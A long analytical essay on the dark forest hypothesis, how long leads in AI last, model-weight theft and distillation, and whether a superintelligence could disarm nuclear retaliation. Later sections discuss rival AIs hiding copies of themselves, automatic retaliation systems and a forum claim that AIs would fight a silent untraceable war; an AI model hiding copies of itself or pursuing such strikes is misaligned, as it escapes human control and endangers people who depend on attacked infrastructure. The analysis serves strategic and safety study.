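A single species that kills others is more plausible than a universe in which every civilization decides to hide or strike first. In *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, Andrews reports that the astrophysicist Moiya McTier objects that some civilizations would be curious instead of afraid. A single friendly greeting would then reveal a civilization to the others. Lane answers that if just one civilization in the galaxy believed in the dark forest, the others would be living in one whether they believed in it or not. But the researcher Karim Jebari told Andrews that if such killers exist, somebody has to explain why they haven't destroyed the Earth.

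The economist Robin Hanson (1996) pointed out in a mailing list message, *low profile*, that a newly discovered civilization might be a trap, because someone could be watching it to see who attacks. Each potential attacker would also prefer to let another take the risk and use its own resources for the strike. If nobody strikes for a while, the potential attackers may all be lying in wait for one another.

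Yu (2015) set out Liu's idea in an academic paper, *The Dark Forest Rule*, published in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Yu compares the idea to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people without a government live in fear of each other. Yu then proposes a revised rule that civilizations should conceal themselves to avoid unknown risks, which leaves out Liu's idea of attacking other civilizations.

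### How superintelligence sharpens the argument

A civilization with advanced AI might go through a technological explosion in less than three hundred years. Lane imagines aliens 100 light-years away who detect signals that people sent in the 2020s. The signals would reach them in the 2120s, and even an attack at the speed of light would not reach Earth until the 2220s. The aliens would have to guess how far humans will have advanced in those two centuries, and AI makes the worst guesses more plausible.

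Naudé believes that any older civilization is probably an AI, which would also give the young one more to fear. He assumes that AI elsewhere will develop much as he expects it to on Earth, where a superintelligence would become a singleton within about forty years and eventually spread through the galaxy. A head start of a few centuries would then be enough to produce a singleton. Naudé acknowledges that such AIs might not behave as people fear. He cites an argument by Gale and colleagues that AIs have not gone through the evolution that made humans suspicious, and might prefer to cooperate with each other or keep apart.

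Solving alignment would reassure distant civilizations even less than it would reassure a rival government, because those civilizations would see only that another one had suddenly become very powerful.

### Naudé's two games

Naudé's case for striking first rests on two games adapted from work by Yasser. In one, Earth does not initially know that an advanced civilization lives at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and then the aliens respond.

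| Earth | Aliens | Earth gets | Aliens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts | Strike | Ruin | A gain |
| Broadcasts | Reply or stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent | Broadcast or stay silent | 0 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens gain by striking and get nothing otherwise, so they strike. Earth foresees this and stays silent. It has no reason to broadcast in any case, because even a friendly reply has a payoff of zero.

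In the other game, the aliens have already heard from Earth and move first.

| Aliens | Earth | Earth gets | Aliens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Has no chance to act | Ruin | A gain |
| Do nothing | Strikes | A gain | Ruin |
| Do nothing | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the aliens leave Earth alone, Earth does best by striking, so the aliens strike first. They would do so even if they knew that Earth would never attack, because they would still gain from striking and would get nothing from leaving Earth alone.

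That gain is questionable because it counts the same danger twice. Naudé describes it as the value of averting a future hostile act by Earth, but this game already has a separate outcome for such an act. Suppose the gain is zero and a strike leaves the attacker even slightly worse off. Then Earth would have no reason to strike if left alone. The aliens would foresee this and do nothing either.

A strike in these games also carries no penalty, always succeeds and has no witnesses. Naudé mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's position, but he leaves this out of the payoffs. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a successful strike and loses 1,000 if it is destroyed. If a strike has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the attacker destroyed, because the victim hits back or somebody else sees the attack, neither side will strike for the gain alone. The aliens might still strike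 out of fear, if they thought Earth was even more likely to attack them for reasons of its own. The decision then depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and Naudé's games provide no way to estimate either.

### What the axioms leave out

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) tries to derive Liu's conclusion formally and finds that the two axioms are not enough. Two civilizations could both put survival first and draw on the same limited matter, yet still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if someone could enforce a treaty between them, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they dealt with each other so often that neither could profit for long by cheating. Ou adds five conditions to rule out these possibilities.

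| Added condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No authority stands above the civilizations | Treaties that somebody enforces |
| Nobody can verify another's intentions | Proof of goodwill |
| Messages travel no faster than light | Frequent dealings, with quick punishment for cheating |
| Technology can advance suddenly | Safely ignoring a weak neighbour |
| Striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival | Relying on defence |

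Liu's novel includes two of these, since unverifiable intentions produce the chain of suspicion and sudden advances are the technological explosion. Neither Ou's model nor Lane's argument relies on Liu's axiom about limited matter, since fear would be enough to cause the conflict. Lane thinks an advanced civilization with a stable population, cheap energy and good recycling would have little use for materials from other stars, which would cost more to transport than to produce at home.

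Even if all five conditions hold, the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of discovery by one percentage point, and that discovery raises its chance of destruction by ten points. Broadcasting then adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. It is worthwhile only if the benefits of contact, plus whatever the civilization saves by not hiding, exceed a thousandth of the value of its survival. But Ou concludes that after two civilizations have found each other, attack and restraint can both be stable, and attack is the safer choice only if strikes usually succeed.

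In an earlier version of the essay, Ou claimed that the chain of suspicion always makes an attack certain eventually. If each civilization has a 10 per cent chance of being a threat, and a peaceful one's chance of attacking out of fear equals the danger it perceives, the danger rises from 10 per cent to 19, then to 27, and reaches 89 after 20 steps. Ou withdrew the claim in September 2026 because neither the axioms nor the added conditions make civilizations respond to fear in this way. For example, if peaceful civilizations attack only when the danger exceeds 30 per cent, none of them ever attacks and the danger stays at 10.

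Ou's estimate of the initial danger also includes civilizations that are harmless now but could become lethal before the next exchange of messages. Suppose 2 per cent are already hostile and a tenth of the rest will soon have a technological explosion. The danger is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12 per cent, and most of it comes from civilizations that wish nobody harm. Ou acknowledges that this assumes a civilization that becomes able to destroy its neighbour will also want to. An aligned superintelligence could be an exception, if its makers' values extended to aliens. It might also reject the axiom that survival comes first, and accept a small risk to its own side to avoid killing billions of innocent strangers.

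### Silence or expansion

People who take the danger seriously disagree about what to do. Liu's reasoning supports staying silent, and Stephen Hawking warned against trying to contact aliens. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin calls for international consultation before anyone deliberately sends messages to the stars. However, he finds Hawking's scenario of aliens plundering the Earth far-fetched. Lane expects that advanced civilizations won't broadcast permanent signals or colonize widely.

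Hanson concluded in 1996 that the best strategy was probably to expand as aggressively as possible, because by the time an enemy came to destroy a solar system, its inhabitants could have turned it into a billion probes and sent them elsewhere. He called this an intuition and wanted someone to test it with a simulation. Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, also see colonization as self-defence. In a passage that Naudé quotes, they argue that even a peaceful species should settle its neighbourhood, because evolution could easily produce an aggressive species on some distant planet, which might otherwise take the nearby resources and eventually overpower its neighbours.

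Naudé recommends faster AI development, economic growth until humanity can expand into the galaxy, and more research on the Fermi paradox. Meanwhile, he suggests, it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, since others might attack such a civilization before it became a threat. But it would be difficult to settle the galaxy without appearing to expand rapidly.

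One of Hanson's suggestions comes closer to reconciling the two policies. A civilization could hide until its technology stopped improving, then grow as fast as it could and send out at least ten billion probes before its enemies arrived. While the civilization was hiding, one careless transmitter could expose everyone, so Hanson thought silence might require strong central policing. An aligned superintelligence could do this policing if it were a singleton, but if it shared the Earth with rivals, it might be unable to stop them from broadcasting.

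The advice to speed up AI is harder to defend. Naudé argues that humanity may eventually fall to an alien AI if it doesn't build a superintelligence, and would have a small chance of survival if it did. But he also reports Hanson's estimate that humanity will meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. An extra century of alignment work would take one five-millionth of that time, while hurrying would make it more likely that a misaligned AI from Earth destroyed humanity first. A hidden attacker nearby would be a better reason to hurry, although if it has already detected Earth's radio signals, its strike may be on the way.

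## How long a lead in AI lasts

Naudé's advice to hurry and the case for a permanent winner on Earth both assume that whoever gets ahead can stay ahead. Nobody has led in superintelligence yet, but companies and countries have led in ordinary AI for long enough to show what shrinks a lead. How long a lead lasts depends a lot on what the leader is ahead in.

| Lead in | What the leader has | What erodes it |
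|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best AI model | Independent discovery, published research, staff who change jobs, theft, imitation of the model's outputs |
| Compute | The most chips, and the power to run them | New chip factories, smuggling, renting chips abroad; cheaper algorithms make a small supply go further |
| Economic output | The largest production | Followers who adopt the same technology and invest heavily |
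| Military power | The strongest forces | Rival arms programmes, and weapons that let a weaker state retaliate |

A lead in capability is the easiest to lose, because a model is information, which is easy to copy. The other leads rest on factories, power stations and armies, which a rival has to build. The leads can also differ greatly in size. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, but the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

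### Gaps between developers

Researchers usually measure a capability gap by how many months ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. It compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can run privately by downloading their weights (the numbers set during training). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a separate comparison for hacking.

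The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on a wider range of subjects. Some of its tests are secret, so developers can't train their models to pass them.

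| Measurement | Models compared | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed, all subjects | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, all subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American, all subjects | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

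AISI's range comes from its two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one released seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. In 2025 AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. However, it warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

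Public benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI estimated eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

The reception of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates the confusion about the American lead. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead, and it did beat the top American models at building web pages. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that one of those models, Claude Fable 5, had come out just 37 days earlier. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated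 company, it completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also took full control of a target program in none of its 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20 successes.

Gaps in percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3 per cent in October. A test on which every model scores near the maximum will show a small gap, however long the follower needs to catch up. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99, but on a secret programming test they scored 44 and 78.

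GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. But every model that has led since 2023 was American. These figures suggest that a country can keep its lead even if none of its companies can, because when one company falls behind, another from the same country can replace it.

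### How followers catch up

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close behind them. He doubts that they discover better methods faster than the leaders do. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It can also pay more for the best researchers.

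Followers can copy what others have discovered. They read published papers, hire staff from the leaders and infer unpublished methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. But leaders can also copy followers, and even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

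Ho thinks followers gain more from distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. He guesses that this lets a follower get several times as much out of its chips, though probably not ten times as much. Distillation works less well when the new model is very small.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of the US lead by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. From the sixteenfold difference in computing power, the institute would expect a lead of about 13 months, but it estimates that distillation cuts this by six and a half months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, the leader would need 256 times as many chips as its rival to get a lead of 26 months from chips alone.

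Some observers think distillation gets too much credit. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3 and attributes the model to skilful work on data, algorithms and training. Anthropic blames large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls for keeping Chinese companies close behind, but it competes with those companies and wants tighter controls.

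The companies' new defences may help settle the question. Anthropic estimates that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that China's lag might grow to nine months as the United States tightened controls on chips and companies resisted distillation.

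A first mover that kept its best system secret would give imitators much less to work with. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies already hold back their strongest models long enough to add about two months to the measured lead. A superintelligence that nobody outside the project could query could not be distilled, but spies could still steal it.

### What theft does to a lead

A model's weights are easy to transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transmit in a little over two hours. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later.

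If a leader is four months ahead and AI has made its research ten times faster, its lead equals forty months of progress at the old pace. A rival still working at that pace would need more than three years to reach the leader's current position. But if a spy copies the weights, the rival can run the same model on the day of the theft, provided it has enough chips.

The lead then starts to grow again. If the rival has fewer chips, the stolen model might speed up its research to only five times the old pace. After eight months the leader will have made 80 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival 40, so the leader will again be 40 months ahead by that measure. The rival will have reached the level the leader was at four months earlier, but it will need another eight months to reach the leader's current level. Measuring the gap by how long ago the leader was at the rival's level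 can therefore make the rival seem closer than it is.

A leader whose advantage is mostly secret knowledge can lose it within hours if that knowledge is stolen. A leader that also has far more chips than its rivals can recover from a theft by training better models, unless the thief steals each of those too or does something irreversible with the first model it stole.

### The American nuclear monopoly

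The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years. American intelligence had expected it to last longer. A CIA report dated three weeks after the Soviet test, before the agency knew about it, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

Espionage accounts for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. The historian David Holloway thinks it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. The most valuable information, that a bomb would work, had been public since Hiroshima.

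Others besides Bertrand Russell considered a first strike. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons. One obstacle was that the United States had only about nine bombs that summer and thirteen a year later. By 1949 it had many more, but a military committee led by Air Force General Hubert Harmon concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industry by only 30 to 40 per cent. It also concluded that the attack alone would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Many Americans also thought a surprise attack would be wrong, and in 1950 President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

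The American atomic monopoly supports the view that capability leads are short, and that even a leader with a unique weapon may be unable or unwilling to disarm its rival. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a bomb design but not the plutonium, so it needed four more years. Stolen model weights are a finished product, though a thief would still need chips, which correspond to uranium in this comparison. AI can also help to improve AI, whereas atomic bombs didn't help anyone design better bombs. And AI companies sell the public access to their models, which the United States never did with its bombs.

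### When a lead reinforces itself

Rivals have time if a lead in AI shrinks by itself, but they may not if the lead reinforces itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models this difference. It defines such an advantage as a state in which feedback keeps widening the gap between two blocs until no policy available to the trailing bloc can restore the balance.

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z) and in hardware (h). These gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the two blocs are equal. The gap in income per person is

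y = ακ + (1 − α)(x + z),

where κ is the gap in other capital and α is capital's share of output. The other gaps change over time as follows:

- dx/dt = φ + λₓx + βz
- dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z z, minus a penalty if deployment has outrun hardware
- dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ_h h

Here φ, ξ and ψ are steady outside influences. Each λ is negative if a gap tends to close by itself, for example because knowledge spreads, and positive if it tends to widen by itself. The other letters represent links between the gaps. These terms allow three kinds of feedback. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which makes λₓ positive. In what Sytsma calls a deployment flywheel, wider use produces data that improve the AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips (μ), which lets it use more AI and earn still more.

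The flywheel can keep a lead growing even if each gap would close by itself. Suppose, ignoring hardware and the outside influences, that imitation shrinks both x and z at 20 per cent a year. Equal gaps then shrink at 10 per cent a year if β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow at 10 per cent a year if both are 0.3. In general, when both gaps would close by themselves, they grow if β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. Even with gaps growing at 10 per cent a year, a bloc that started with 10 per cent more income than another would need about 39 years to become a hundred times as rich.

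In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma reports running the full model with 4,000 combinations of input values and counting how often the income gap reached a hundredfold and was still growing. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs met both conditions, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how fast capital adjusted. Of those, 96 per cent involved an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress. Only 82 runs met the conditions without one, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three years.

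The follower did best by acting early. Sytsma tested a policy of slowing the leader's research and restricting its ability to scale up. The policy could include the kind of sabotage MAIM proposes. When the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the policy still prevented more than 90 per cent of the hardware and flywheel cases, but only 12 per cent of the intelligence explosions.

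These percentages depend on the ranges of numbers he tried and are not probabilities. The model assumes that AI can do all human work and that nobody loses control of it. It includes only two blocs and covers income but not military power.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

Self-improvement drives nearly all of Sytsma's decisive cases, so the pace of recent progress matters a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Progress on a separate measure by METR, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by about 40 per cent that October. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more training by trial and error. People developed those methods, so the change is only weak evidence that AI had begun to accelerate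 its own development.

Later scores don't clearly show another acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, one of the strongest models of February 2025 scored 142, GPT-5 scored 150 that August, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 1.5 points a month over the first period and 1.1 over the second, but each score has a margin of error of several points. A company that uses its best AI privately for research may also be further ahead than its public models show.

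Ho judged in April 2026 that the help AI companies get from their own models was perhaps noticeable but hadn't transformed the competition. He expects that to change within a few years, and thinks this help could widen the leader's advantage even if its share of chips stayed the same. A shortage of chips might slow this, because a company that replaced a hundred human researchers with a million AI ones would still have to run all their experiments on the same computers.

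The current acceleration is much too small to turn a lead of months into dominance. If research is 1.9 times as fast as before, a seven-month lead is worth about 13 months at the old pace. Research would have to run about fifty times as fast as before to make that lead worth the thirty years in Kokotajlo's argument. That may happen, but it would be a far greater speedup than any measured so far.

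### Stopping every later project

Even a leader that achieved this would have to use its advantage before it faded. Being better than existing rivals is enough to lead at one moment, but staying the only superintelligence also requires stopping projects that nobody has started yet, including some by people who haven't been born.

There are already many candidates. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If the leader has to watch 30 developers and has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one in any given year, its chance of stopping them all is about 74 per cent over one year and about 5 per cent over ten.

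More efficient algorithms would increase the number of adversaries that the leader might be unable to neutralize. If the cost of training a dangerous system fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed a billion dollars today would need about $17,000 in ten years. The leader could no longer concentrate on a few giant data centres, and it couldn't recall open models that people had already downloaded. It might do better by controlling the supply of advanced chips, since only a few companies can make them, but it would also have to find the chips already in use.

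A superintelligence might be far better at inspection than any human inspectors, and it could keep improving while its rivals were held back. But it would still need access to every country. A government with nuclear weapons could refuse to let it in and threaten to retaliate if anyone destroyed the country's data centres.

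## Whether retaliation survives a superintelligent first strike

That threat restrains the leader only if some of the government's weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, considered whether AI could make such retaliation impossible. They doubt it could, unless AI progress is very sudden. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to destroy every weapon at once, cut the government off from its forces, or shoot down whatever it launched, and could also combine these methods. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 200 missiles and defences stopped 80 per cent of the remaining ten, two would still get through.

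### What protects nuclear forces

In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press gives three reasons why nuclear weapons suit retaliation. They are small enough to hide, so destructive that an attacker can't risk missing even a few, and hard to stop in flight.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay under water for months, and radar hardly penetrates seawater, so a hunter has to rely mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. A single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges, often at night or under cloud. Missile silos can't move, but thick concrete protects them from all but a very close hit, and a government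 can build so many that an attacker would use up much of its arsenal on them.

Some governments also plan for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, its apparent purpose was to launch all the remaining missiles automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the leadership had fallen silent. (Other accounts say that a few officers in a bunker had to make the final decision.)

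### Why arsenals may be easier to destroy

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. By Press's figures, two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance now. If Russia had 200 silos, an average of eight would survive, down from 42. Attack plans used to assign no more than two warheads to each silo, because one explosion could destroy the next warhead as it arrived. Better accuracy has eased this problem. If each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, sending three per silo would leave fewer than two of the 200 intact on average.

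Sensors have improved too. Satellites can follow moving vehicles by radar, drones can watch a site for many hours, and AI can sort through the results. Winter-Levy agrees that finding missile trucks is the kind of problem AI is good at, since governments already collect more data than their analysts can examine. AI might also find submarines by combining sonar with measurements of slight disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and faint wakes on the surface. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean.

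A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, quotes a warning Lieber and Press gave more than a decade earlier that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China. Nobody has tried, so the claim remains untested. China used to accept a vulnerable arsenal, but according to Press it is now building one that could reliably retaliate. Better ways of destroying weapons can therefore lead a rival to build more of them.

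### Decoys, netting and deception

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders can respond cheaply, such as by covering roads with netting, making their missile trucks drive faster, or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. If a state with 100 missile trucks adds 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that sends two warheads at each vehicle needs 2,000 warheads instead of 200. Winter-Levy also cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

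The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues more generally in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help people deceive as well as detect, so better sensors may not make anyone more certain. Geist has also argued that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise, and that it will improve as it gets more data on real submarines and trucks. Geist's case is strongest when both sides have capable AI. A state without it would have to choose decoys that fool a superintelligence, and might have no way of knowing whether they worked.

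Missile defence is difficult because a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and an attacker can add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Press is more impressed by recent progress, including naval radars 35 times as sensitive as earlier ones. Missile defence is also easier after a first strike, when few missiles are left. But Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences, and a government could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's country before a war.

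Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems. The United States has more than 150 of these systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker that tests its software on the real network risks the victim noticing and mistaking the test for the start of a war. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, though a delay could give the attacker time to find more submarines.

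### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose a weaker state has 200 weapons in separate places, and a superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it destroys them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, which leaves about an 87 per cent chance that at least one survives. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 per cent against each weapon, or about one miss in 20,000.

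Having more weapons helps only if they are in different places. If the state put all 200 warheads on four submarines, the attacker would have a 96 per cent chance of sinking all four, although any submarine that escaped would carry 50 warheads.

A shared flaw changes the result even more. Suppose all 200 missiles use the same software, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling it. The attack will disable either every missile or none. Each missile still has a 99 per cent chance of being disabled, but the chance that any survive falls from 87 per cent to 1 per cent. A superintelligence would probably look for flaws like this, because they make the size of the arsenal irrelevant.

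The attacker can have a shared flaw too. It may believe it has a 0.99995 chance of destroying each weapon when there is a 5 per cent chance that decoys have fooled it about where the weapons are. Its chance of complete success is then about 94 per cent, and better missiles can't raise that above 95 per cent. It can't rehearse the whole attack to find out whether it has been fooled.

Experts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think even a small chance of terrible retaliation will deter almost anyone, and pessimists who want a force that would deter a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when building their own forces. Winter-Levy adds that American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a strike that destroys most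 of an arsenal can be worthwhile.

### When there is no time to respond

Countermeasures work only if a state knows it needs them. Filling the oceans with sensors would take years, and other governments would see it happening. But they might not notice if an AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that a government already collected. Winter-Levy thinks this could give one side time to attack successfully before the other had adapted. Pimpale (2026) also warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction, and notes that a successful first strike could start and end a war within hours.

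Human caution might still prevent an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then risk the country on that claim. An aligned superintelligence would face this doubt only if it needed a president's approval.

Fear of a disarming first strike can do damage even if no one has an AI system capable of one. An older RAND paper, reported in ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, said the main danger was that AI could encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. A government that feared for its arsenal might let junior commanders launch missiles without orders, which would make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely.

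A commentary from LawAI, a law and AI research institute, warns that if AI threatens nuclear deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which will endanger everyone no matter who wins the AI race.

### Retaliation by a rival AI

A rival AI could hide copies of itself instead of submarines. The same arithmetic would apply to 200 hidden copies, which would be far cheaper. But unlike a submarine, which carries its own weapons, a copy is only a file until it gets access to computers. An attacker that controlled most of the world's data centres could hunt for the copy while it was still weak. Hidden copies might therefore make a rival impossible to neutralize but give it little power to deter an attack.

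The rival could instead set up retaliation that happens automatically if the rival stops sending a regular signal. Automation may make a threat more believable, because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. But an automatic system can go off by mistake, and even a small yearly risk of that adds up over a century. It also deters only those who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, but those promises would not bind a rival AI.

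A surviving copy also has to identify the attacker and be able to harm it. If there is an 87 per cent chance that a copy survives, a 50 per cent chance that it identifies the attacker and a 20 per cent chance that it can then do serious harm, the attacker faces only about a 9 per cent chance of punishment.

One contributor to an online forum expects rival AIs to fight a silent war, in which each stays hidden until it can remove a rival completely in a single untraceable strike. The contributor claims that an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting this way, so nothing like nuclear deterrence would prevent such a war. A reader objected that an AI can't be sure of a rival's weaknesses without breaking into its systems, which might give the attacker away, and that destroying offline backups would require physical attacks that people would notice. The contributor replied that people might see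 the damage without learning who caused it.

Another of the reader's objections is harder to answer. A weaker AI that expected a perfect strike against it would have good reason to attack first, even clumsily, to force the stronger one to defend itself. The contributor accepted that an AI might do this if waiting was clearly worse. If many AIs were in that position, the war would not stay silent for long. An aligned system also wouldn't regard the war as harmless, since hospitals and power grids might depend on the computers under attack.

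### Why it is easier to deter a system that values people

The economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for when a first strike against a nuclear power is worthwhile. Let V be the value of disarming the enemy, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the cost of nuclear war if it fails, and I the outlay on the attack. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting is worth zero, because the threat of retaliation preserves the peace. The two are equal when V reaches the threshold

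V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 1, D is 1,000 and the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, V* is about 112. At a 99 per cent chance, it falls to about 11.

The same formula shows why hostages matter more to an aligned system. It implies that a strike is worthwhile only if π is at least (I + D)/(V + D). The following table uses V = 100 and I = 1.

| Cost of a failed strike to the attacker (D) | Smallest chance of success that makes a strike worthwhile |
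|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A misaligned AI that cares only about its own hardware might be in the top row, because losing cities to its enemy's missiles wouldn't matter to it. To deter it, the enemy would have to threaten data centres and power stations. An aligned system that counts every death as a serious loss might be in the bottom row, where it would need a success rate of 0.99995 against each of 200 independent weapons.

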